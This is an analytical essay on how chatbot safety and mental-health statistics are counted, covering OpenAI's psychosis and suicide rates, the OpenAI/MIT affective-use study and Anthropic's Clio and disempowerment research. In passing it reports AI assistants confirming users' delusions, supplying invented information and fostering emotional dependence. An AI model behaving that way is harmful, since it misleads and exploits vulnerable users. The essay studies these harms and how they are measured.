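Most press accounts turned the user rates into numbers of people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, so 0.15% came to 1.2 million people. ABC7 News based its headline on that figure, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also used the user rates, and wrote of "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two groups total 1.2 million people if they overlap completely and 2.4 million if they don't overlap at all.

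Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* converted both units, using 18 billion messages a week.

| Sign | People per week | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 1.2 million | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 1.2 million | 5.4 million |

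The message figures are smaller than the user figures as percentages but larger as counts. A writer could use the same estimate to make suicidal conversations look rare, by quoting 0.05% of messages, or common, by quoting 9 million messages.

Gizmodo also added the three groups to get "nearly three million people", which counts anyone in two or more groups more than once. The true total lies between 1.2 million and 2.96 million. In its account of suicide risk, Gizmodo presented the 9 million messages as coming from the 1.2 million people, although the two figures use different definitions.

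DIGIT reported the 0.05% of messages as 0.05% of conversations. The two percentages would match only by coincidence. If conversations averaged five messages, 0.05% of messages could come from as many as 0.25% of conversations, or from far fewer if the flagged messages were concentrated in long conversations. HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) used the right unit but included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania. OpenAI's separate figure for suicidal planning or intent is more than twice as high.

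### Classifier errors on rare events

OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably. It also describes a tradeoff between precision, the fraction of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the fraction of unsafe conversations that its system flags, and says it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

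OpenAI reports that about one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If that were the true rate, a million messages would include 100 with such signs. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision would be about 8%, and the measured rate would be 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

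If the provider knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (recall − f)

Suppose the measured rate is 0.01% and recall is 80%. If f, the fraction of harmless messages that the classifier flags, is 0.002%, the true rate is 0.01%. If f is 0.008%, the true rate is 0.0025%. Flagging six more harmless messages in every 100,000 therefore cuts the estimated true rate to a quarter. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its figures this way.

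Recall is harder to estimate than precision. Reviewers can measure precision by reading a few hundred flagged messages. To measure recall, they have to find the messages the classifier missed, which at 90% recall are ten in a million.

Random sampling adds further error. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten with signs of psychosis or mania, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.005% to 0.018%. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that an event must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. The October post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for its prevalence estimates.

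False alarms distort the user rate more than the message rate. For every million weekly users, OpenAI's figures imply about 2,500 messages flagged for psychosis or mania and 700 flagged users. If 350 of those messages were false alarms, each from a different user with no real signs, false alarms would make up 14% of the flagged messages but half of the flagged users.

| | Messages | Users |
|---|---|---|
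| Flagged | 2,500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 350 | 350 |
| Precision | 86% | 50% |

Only one in seven flagged messages is a false alarm, but half of the flagged users are. The real cases would then be 350 people who sent about six flagged messages each, instead of 700 people who sent between three and four. A real case usually produces several flagged messages and a scattered false alarm produces only one, but each counts as one user.

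The reported user rate also limits how many false alarms can come from separate users. More than 700 such false alarms per million users, or 28% of the flagged messages, would alone produce more flagged users than OpenAI reported. This limit does not apply to repeated false alarms from the same user. A novelist who spends a week writing about a character with psychosis might set off the classifier 50 times but count as one user.

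Missed messages have the opposite effect and distort the message rate more than the user rate. If the classifier misses half of the worrying messages at random, the measured message rate is halved, but someone who sends four of them still has a 94% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 50% for someone who sends only one. However, misses are probably not random. A person who always writes indirectly, or in a language the classifier handles badly, could send many such messages without being flagged.

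### The fall in undesired responses

The October post also reports that updates to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. The prevalence figures could stay the same despite this improvement, because they describe signs of distress among users rather than the quality of the assistant's answers.

The denominator is also different, because OpenAI counted responses in challenging mental-health conversations. For psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the share of those responses that did not fully comply with its guidelines fell by 65% in live traffic compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The share also fell by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

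OpenAI did not publish the rates of undesired responses before and after, so no one outside the company can convert the percentage reductions into numbers of responses. If each of the 1.8 million weekly messages with signs of psychosis or mania got one reply, and 10% of those replies had been undesired, a 65% reduction would cut the weekly total of undesired replies from 180,000 to 63,000. If 1% had been undesired, the total would fall from 18,000 to 6,300.

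The post also includes results from automated tests on difficult conversations and from clinicians who compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Undesired responses in difficult tests, before and after | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |
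| Fall in those tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall from GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the test percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. ABC7 News nevertheless took the 9% for suicide and self-harm to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help "9% of the time". For the same reason, multiplying 9% by the 1.2 million people who show suicidal intent each week would not show how many of them ChatGPT fails to direct to help.

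*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* similarly applied failure rates based on OpenAI's difficult conversations to its 12 million conversations from 2025, to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. It assumed failure rates of 60% up to July, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year, which gave about 4 million harmful conversations. If chatbots fail less often in typical conversations than in those chosen because they cause failures, this estimate is too high, possibly by a large factor. The paper's conclusion that harm per conversation fell is safer, because it only requires failure rates to move in the same direction in tests and in real use.

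Whether a new model appears better or worse than its predecessor can also depend on the sample. In November 2025 OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with its predecessor in difficult tests and on live users. On mental health, the new model did slightly worse in the tests and slightly better with live users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The live result had low statistical confidence because undesired responses were very rare and the trial was small.

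OpenAI has since also measured the assistant's misbehaviour as a share of all traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from ChatGPT conversations, graded the assistant's next response, and reported rates per 100,000 turns. On that scale, 0.01% of messages is 10 per 100,000. The sample excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their data. It also excluded Temporary Chats, which some people may prefer for the conversations in which they are most distressed.

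## The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI's rates don't show whether the worrying messages come from many people who each send a few or from a few people who send many. An earlier study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, March 2025), looked at how emotional use of ChatGPT is spread across users. In the first part, OpenAI ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations on its platform. In the second, the two organisations ran a 28-day trial with 981 people and measured changes in their loneliness, social life and dependence on the chatbot.

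### The platform study and its power users

OpenAI looked for "affective cues", signs that emotion plays a part in an exchange. It wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt for a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check whether the conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, compulsive use or dependence on the assistant. Twenty narrow ones check for particular signs, such as a user seeking comfort or an assistant calling the user "honey". A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one returns a yes, which saves computing because many conversations contain little emotion.

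The platform half involved about 36 million classifications, or roughly 12 per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, gives the study's size as "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That figure seems to count each classifier's answer as an interaction, which makes the study sound more than ten times as large as it was.

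OpenAI compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets them talk to ChatGPT aloud. The control group was a random sample of those users. The power users were people who ranked among the day's top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day of the study. They stayed in the group until the study ended, so it grew as more people reached the top 1,000.

Under this rule, someone who talked to ChatGPT for one very long day counted as a power user, while someone who ranked 1,500th every day for three months did not. One day's message count does not measure how often people turn to a chatbot or how their use changes over time. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that these may be better signs of dependence than the length of a single session. OpenAI's records also begin only once a person is already a heavy user, which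 Phang and colleagues acknowledge may bias what they observed. It is therefore impossible to tell from the records whether emotional conversations came before the heavy use or grew out of it.

Power users triggered all the classifiers more often than control users did, and some of them, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. The two groups differed less when OpenAI asked them directly. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. (The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so it probably missed many of the people it was about.)

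To see how emotional use was distributed, OpenAI looked at the roughly 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, it ranked these users by the share of their conversations that triggered the classifier. For most classifiers, most users had a share below about 1%. The tenth of users with the highest shares triggered the classifiers regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

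Heavy use is therefore quite different from emotional use. Most conversations in a random sample from power users would contain little emotion, such as language practice or requests for facts. (These examples are hypothetical, since OpenAI published no breakdown of the power users' topics.) The last decile, about 600 people, also differs from one classifier to the next, because OpenAI sorted the users separately for each. For example, the users whom the assistant most often called "honey" may differ from those who most often sought comfort.

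Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use. This is probably right, but ranking users by the share of their conversations that contain emotional cues doesn't establish it on its own, because the ranking ignores how many conversations each user had. A user with emotional cues in 60% of 10 conversations contributes 6 emotional conversations, while one with cues in 5% of 400 contributes 20. Phang and colleagues do not report what fraction of all emotional conversations came from the top decile of users.

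The 3 million conversations aren't a representative sample of ChatGPT use either, because OpenAI classified every voice conversation of the power users but only a random selection of the control users' conversations. OpenAI describes emotional engagement as rare because the vast majority of the conversations it assessed had no affective cues. Since the sample over-represents power users, who trigger the classifiers most, cues are probably even rarer in voice conversations as a whole.

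### The trial, by decile of use

OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 finished it. They assigned each person at random to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a formal and distant voice, or a warm and engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit.

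The companion paper on the trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The participants held 31,857 conversations with more than 300,000 messages, or about 32 conversations per person and nine or ten messages per conversation.

Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, but a few used it for much longer. Phang and colleagues divided the participants by total time into deciles of about 98 people. Longer use was associated with less socialising, more emotional dependence on ChatGPT and more problematic use, a measure of addiction-like behaviour such as loss of control. In the highest deciles, the changes from the start of the trial were statistically significant for all three. The heaviest users also triggered the classifiers more often, and among people who chose their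 own topics, small talk made up a larger share of conversations as use increased.

Time spent with ChatGPT was a weak predictor of the change in any one participant's socialising. The correlation was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation between participants.

The average participant was less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier than those who used it less. Someone who saw only the overall average would have concluded that loneliness was not a concern.

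The effect of the assigned version is less clear. According to Phang and colleagues, people assigned either voice did better than those assigned text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use, once the analysis controlled for time spent. That adjustment could distort the comparison, because the version may itself have affected how long people talked. The most common condition in the top decile was the engaging voice with no set topic. A revised version of the companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned versions or topics. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

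The usage times are rough estimates. If the next message came within a minute, the researchers counted the gap as time spent, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds. Three minutes spent typing one long message would count as 15 seconds, so the method probably places some heavy text users in too low a decile.

### What averages and samples hide

Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform". How far this holds depends on the unit of sampling. By the covariance identity, the emotional share of all messages is higher than the average of each user's emotional share when heavier users' messages are more often emotional, as they seem to be here.

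Suppose a platform has a million users. Of these, 1,000 are heavy users who each send 500 messages a week. The rest each send 25 messages a week, of which 0.5% are emotional. In one month a quarter of the heavy users' messages are emotional, and after a later change to the assistant, half are.

| Emotional share of heavy users' messages | Average over users | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
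| 25% | 0.52% | 0.98% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 1.47% |

The average over users hardly changes, so an analyst would mistake the difference for noise. The message rate rises by half, which a sample of 10,000 messages would easily detect. On this platform, the warning holds for averages over users but is too pessimistic about message samples.

But the message rate still does not show who is affected. Two-thirds of the emotional messages come from one user in a thousand. The rate would also be 1.47% if 1.47% of every user's messages were emotional, and a provider would then have no reason to worry about anyone in particular. A reviewer with 10,000 messages would find about 147 emotional ones, 98 of them from heavy users, but could not tell which ones those were without looking up how much each sender writes.

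Drawing users at random and reading everything they wrote would show the pattern if the sample included heavy users, but a sample of 1,000 users has a 37% chance of including none. OpenAI avoided this problem by selecting its power users separately from the random control group, which is a form of stratified sampling. It also kept each conversation linked to an account, which it needed in order to sort people by their share of emotional conversations.

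However, the researchers used questionnaires to learn about participants' lives, such as whether they had stopped seeing friends. The trial's main findings depended on these answers and could not have come from any sample of messages.

### The any-message rule and its correction

In the trial, each narrow classifier judged a single message or a single exchange between user and assistant. Phang and colleagues then applied the any-message rule, counting a whole conversation as positive if any part of it was flagged. They acknowledge that this produces more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier independently misjudged 1% of harmless messages, it would wrongly flag 5% of harmless 5-message conversations and 39% of harmless 50-message ones. Heavy users in the trial tended to have longer conversations, so some of their higher rates could have come from classifier errors alone.

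The two-step design reduces the number of false flags, because a narrow classifier runs only on conversations that a broad one has flagged. If the broad classifiers wrongly flagged one in ten harmless conversations of 50 messages, that narrow classifier would falsely flag only about 4% of such conversations. However, the broad classifiers judge the whole conversation, and they may also be more likely to flag a long one.

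In an appendix, Phang and colleagues correct for length by putting all long conversations on the same footing. They choose a standard length K and ask how likely it is that K messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one positive. For a conversation with N judged messages, of which m are positive, the score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages out of N. Conversations shorter than K keep their original score of 0 or 1. The paper doesn't give the value of K. With K = 5, a conversation of 50 messages would score as follows.

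| Positive messages out of 50 | Any-message rule | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.97 |

Five messages drawn at random from a harmless conversation contain at least one false alarm 5% of the time, whether the conversation has 5 messages or 50. The correction therefore gives both conversations the same average score. False alarms still occur, but they no longer accumulate in long conversations.

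The corrected score reduces the weight of a single true sign as much as that of a single false one. If a user mentions once in 50 messages that ChatGPT is their only friend, the conversation counts as a tenth of a positive. The score suits monitoring that measures how emotional conversations are, but it would be a poor choice for finding a rare statement that matters even if it occurs once.

When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to the trial, the highest deciles were relatively lower than before, but the pattern across deciles was similar. Longer conversations therefore explain only part of the heavy users' higher rates. The rest of the paper uses uncorrected scores unless otherwise noted.

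They tested the correction only on the trial. On the platform, OpenAI gave the model each whole conversation and asked for a single answer, so the formula could not be applied without a count of positive messages. A model that reads 50 messages may still be more likely to answer yes than one that reads five. If power users also had longer conversations than control users, this could account for some of the difference between them, but the researchers do not estimate how much.

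### One trial, counted in two ways

The two papers on the trial applied classifiers to the same conversations but counted the results differently. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of conversations that triggered a classifier, while Fang and colleagues calculated the share of messages.

Text was not less emotional than voice, whether cues were counted by message or by conversation. By message, participants who used text showed more affective cues than those who used voice. By conversation, the assistant showed more cues in text than with either voice, but users' cues followed no similarly clear order. OpenAI qualifies the finding about text as holding "when averaging across messages".

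Part of the difference could come from the way people talk. Phang and colleagues point out that people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT about a bad day. In text this takes four messages, one of which mentions loneliness. Aloud, the same account takes 12 shorter messages, two of which mention it. Text then looks more emotional when messages are counted (25% against 17%), even though each conversation counts as one positive. The extra messages also give a classifier more chances to wrongly flag the voice conversation, which would raise the share of voice conversations flagged but not the share of voice messages.

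This cannot explain the whole result, because the assistant's cues were still more common in text when counted by conversation. But a comparison of text with voice still needs a stated unit, because message size differs between the two.

In a separate set of 398,707 conversations on the platform from October and November 2024, most classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. This result and the trial's are both counted by conversation, so the unit of sampling does not explain why they differ. The more likely reason is that people on the platform, unlike those in the trial, could choose how they talked to ChatGPT, and those who wanted emotional support tended to choose voice.

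The papers also agree on the central result that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. This agreement was expected because both papers took loneliness, socialising and dependence from the same questionnaires, with one set of answers per person.

### Heavy use and well-being

The researchers assigned the versions of ChatGPT at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Loneliness could lead to heavy use, heavy use could lead to loneliness, or an event during the trial, such as a breakup, could lead to both. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. Phang and colleagues report that longer use still predicted less socialising at the end after controlling for participants' starting levels. This makes it less likely that initial differences explain the whole result, but it does not rule out the effect of something that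 happened during the trial.

The study has other limitations. Both halves used English conversations and excluded people who reported being under 18, and the trial had only US participants. The platform half covered only voice users in late 2024 and the models they used then. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and 28 days may be too short for people's emotional lives to change much. More than 60% of those recruited did not complete the trial, and because it required daily use, it had no truly light users for comparison.

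A later study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed people for longer. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensely at the start tended to still do so. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The link through in-person contact was small, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use. Because the survey measured chatbot use and time with people at the same follow-up, people may instead have turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends.

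PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes another longitudinal study. It found that people who felt more isolated used chatbots more for company four months later, and that people who had increased this use then tended to feel more isolated.

The best evidence that a chatbot can cause dependence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an experiment in which some participants talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others to one that avoided it. For every 23 people who talked to the relationship-seeking AI, one more showed a pattern of dependence than with the other AI, meaning that attachment persisted even as the conversations became less enjoyable. When the conversations were also emotional instead of political, it was one more in every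 11. The trial by OpenAI and MIT found no such effect from its engaging voice, possibly because its engaging and formal voices differed less than the two AIs in this experiment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the link between emotional dependence and heavy use as a correlation. It says the wider evidence on chatbots and mental health is limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

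Long studies also have their own sampling problem. Of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached a second time, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had used it most intensely at the start were the most likely to still be using it. If a provider samples its current users each year, people who were heavy users from the start will make up a growing share of those who remain from an earlier year. Average use among those who remain can rise even if nobody uses the chatbot more than before.

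## Anthropic's conversation samples: Clio and the disempowerment study

OpenAI gave its mental-health rates by user as well as by message, but Anthropic usually reports only shares of conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that is a simple share of the sample, it is about five conversations, which could have come from five people or from one person trying five times.

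Many of Anthropic's usage figures come from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each, and they too received results as percentages of conversations.

### How Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues describe a process with five main steps.

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from consumer accounts on Claude.ai.
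2. Clio extracts "facets", or attributes, of each conversation. Ordinary software counts the turns, while a small language model answers questions such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details.
3. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means groups the closest ones into clusters, and Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
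4. A larger language model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with 50 from just outside it for contrast, and writes a name and a short description.
5. A model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category. In a privacy test on real conversations, about 10% of the raw transcripts contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

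For a question such as what the user asked for, Clio produces one summary per conversation, however many subjects came up. When staff checked 200 summaries by hand, most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the model had left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. For harmful requests, Clio therefore works somewhat like the any-message rule.

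### Two ways to draw the sample

Anthropic used two sampling methods for the results in the Clio paper. In one, it drew conversations directly, so long and short conversations had the same chance of selection. In the other, it drew individual model outputs and kept only the latest sampled output from each conversation, which still favours long conversations.

| Analysis | Conversations | What Anthropic drew | Dates in 2024 |
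|---|---|---|---|
| General use of Claude.ai | 1,000,000 | Conversations | 17–24 October |
| Accuracy of safety classifiers | 500,000 | Conversations | 31 October–13 November |
| Differences between languages | 2,281,911 | Outputs | 24 October–13 November |
| Privacy test | 25,000 | Outputs | 8–14 November |

When Anthropic samples outputs, the inclusion formula for users also applies to conversations, with outputs counted instead of messages. The paper does not give the sampling rate, so the table shows three possible rates.

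| Outputs sampled | Chance for a 2-output conversation | Chance for a 100-output conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 48 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 63% | 32 |
| 10% | 19% | nearly 100% | 5 |

This method also cuts transcripts short, because Clio receives each conversation only up to the sampled output. Suppose a 100-output conversation turns harmful at output 81. At a sampling rate of 1%, it has a 63% chance of entering the sample, but only an 18% chance of entering with any of the harmful part included. The method therefore over-represents long conversations and partly hides harms that develop late in them. Sampling conversations directly avoids both problems, since Clio then receives the transcript up to the most recent turn.

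This bias matters more for some results than for others. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for the elderly. If Japanese speakers held longer conversations in general, the effect would largely cancel out, because the share of Japanese would rise both in the elder-care cluster and in the whole sample. The comparison would mislead only if Japanese conversations were unusually long on this topic. In the privacy test, the bias probably made the raw transcripts look more revealing than average, since a long conversation has more room for personal details.

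### The minimum number of accounts

A cluster of conversations from just one family or small company could reveal who they are, even if its description contains no names. Anthropic therefore requires each published insight to represent a "meaningful diversity of users".

The same rule hides any harm confined to one or two people, however often it happens to them. On the invented platform, harm A occurs in 20 conversations with 2 heavy users, and harm B occurs in 9 conversations, each with a different light user. If Clio put each harm in its own cluster and required at least five conversations from at least five accounts, it would drop harm A and publish harm B, even though harm A occurs in more than twice as many conversations.

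According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy testers from Imperial College London could not identify any user from the outside groups' results, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source tool. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes "substantially", which will also remove more of the small clusters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* and concluded that small minimum sizes and the other layers of protection do not guarantee privacy.

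For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimums and the privacy audit. A few authorised staff can then trace results back to accounts, so a harm that affects one person is still in the data. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Much of this weakness comes from how Clio describes clusters. A lone harmful conversation will usually end up in a large cluster of loosely similar ones. If that cluster holds 1,000 conversations, the model that names it reads 50 of the summaries and has a 5% chance of reading the harmful one. Even then, its instructions are to choose a name that fits most of the summaries rather than one or two. Average scores do not help much either. If the harmful conversation gets a concern score of 5 and the other 999 each get a 1, the cluster's average is 1.004. A classifier that judges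 each conversation separately avoids this problem, and Anthropic also uses such classifiers.

### Abuse spread over many accounts

Clio is better suited to detecting abuse by many accounts doing the same thing. Besides the network that generated search-engine keywords, Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic says it does not generally ban an account for one sexually explicit request. It banned the role-play accounts because they were coordinated, which nobody could have established from a single conversation.

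A sample of conversations can reveal such a network more clearly than a sample of users. Suppose a million accounts hold 5 million conversations, and a network of 200 accounts holds 50 of those conversations each. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 200 from the network, spread over about 127 accounts. A random sample of 20,000 accounts would yield about as many conversations overall and about as many from the network, but the network's conversations would come from only four accounts. Analysts would recognise coordination much more easily among 127 accounts than among four.

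However, they could count those accounts only if each conversation in the sample was still linked to its account. Without that link, the 200 similar conversations could have come from a single user. A network may also be too small to form its own cluster. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret so that abusers cannot work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

### The disempowerment study

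Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or later does, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating it as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.

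The sample contained 1,499,397 interactions from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233.

Severe reality distortion potential, in which the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300. That rating describes the user's state, such as an acute crisis, and does not mean that the assistant did anything wrong. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it.

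About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. The overall rate therefore depends on how much people use Claude for programming. These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.076%, which covers only severe reality distortion potential across all topics. But if the number of programming conversations doubled and the added ones contained no severe cases, that figure would fall to 0.054% without anyone being safer.

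The 0.076% is also not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users, based on signs in their messages, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations, based on how the assistant responds.

### Judging a habit from one transcript

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one transcript at a time, but several of their ratings describe how a person behaves over time. A user with severe dependence cannot get through the day without the AI. A user with severe action distortion potential hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Even a moderate rating for value judgement distortion potential applies only to someone who regularly consults the AI about right and wrong.

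A model can recognise such a habit in a single transcript only if the user mentions it or repeats the behaviour within that conversation. Suppose two people each ask Claude what to do 40 times in a week. One asks every question in the same thread, producing one conversation that the model may well rate severe. The other opens a new thread for each question, producing 40 conversations that the model will probably rate mild at most. The two people are equally dependent, but the first raises the severe rate, while the second lowers it by adding 40 conversations to the denominator.

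The published descriptions of severe cases fit this explanation. Conversations in one cluster of severely dependent users ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, and those in a cluster about romantic attachment ran from 15 to more than 200. Long conversations may carry more risk, but they also give the model more evidence of a habit, and the study cannot separate these two effects.

Sharma and colleagues describe their data as randomly sampled interactions, which could mean either of Clio's two methods. If Anthropic sampled conversations directly, 0.076% is the share of conversations that were severe. If it sampled outputs, the figure is probably too high, because long conversations are over-represented. For example, if severe conversations averaged 50 outputs and all others averaged 5, sampling a small fraction of outputs would over-represent the severe ones about tenfold, so the true share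 would be nearer 0.008%. The shortened transcripts would partly offset this because they leave out harm that came late.

### From 76,000 conversations to a number of people

Sharma and colleagues show that a low rate can still mean many cases by imagining a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 conversations a day would involve severe reality distortion potential. They consider 100 million a conservative assumption given the size of ChatGPT. It is not a count of conversations with Claude, and they expect rates to differ between assistants.

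The estimate of 76,000 is a daily number of conversations, not people. Converting it to people would require knowing how many such conversations each affected person has, and the study did not link conversations to users. Over a week, the estimate comes to 532,000 conversations, which could mean 532,000 people if each had one, or only 19,000 if the same people had four every day. The weekly total may also count a thread more than once if it continues for several days.

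If Sharma and colleagues kept Clio's usual minimum number of accounts per cluster, each published cluster must have come from several accounts. This rules out one person having produced a whole cluster, but the range is still too wide to be useful.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Sharma and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals with the Wilson score method, a standard formula for percentages that treats every conversation as an independent draw. The rate of adopted distorted beliefs was 0.048%, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The formula gives that interval for 720 independent cases among 1.5 million conversations, so the interval does not account for the fact that several cases could have come from one user.

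This may not matter for the week itself. If Anthropic drew conversations directly and at random, the interval is valid for the share of that week's conversations, even if one person wrote dozens of the flagged ones, because each draw was equally likely to select any conversation. It matters when someone uses the figure to predict other weeks. If a few persistent users account for most of the cases, the rate can change considerably when one of them leaves or another arrives.

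Suppose each affected user has k flagged conversations a week, different people are affected each week, and the sample contains a fraction f of all conversations. The variance is then larger than the formula implies by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)f

This is a version of the design effect. With k = 20, an interval meant to apply to other weeks should be about 9% wider if Anthropic sampled 1% of conversations, 70% wider if it sampled 10%, and more than three times as wide if it sampled half. The study does not report what fraction of conversations was sampled. Anthropic's samples can include the same person more than once. According to Anthropic, one set of about 400,000 coding sessions came from about 235,000 people.

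Errors in the ratings are probably a larger source of uncertainty. For the 0.076%, the Wilson method gives an interval of about 0.072% to 0.080%. But in a test on 5,000 other conversations, the first, smaller model wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential or a moderate or severe amplifying factor. If it missed severe reality distortion potential equally often, the rate would be about 0.086%, which is outside the interval. (Its misses were less frequent for moderate and severe cases than for mild ones, so the correction may be smaller.)

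The larger model may also confuse neighbouring levels. Its ratings matched a human's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. It rated about 7,200 conversations as having moderate or severe reality distortion potential, of which 1,140 were severe and roughly 6,000 moderate. If 600 of the severe cases were really moderate, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong, although each would be off by only one level. Errors in the other direction would make the severe rate too low. Sharma and colleagues say that their approach gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

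### The trend in user feedback

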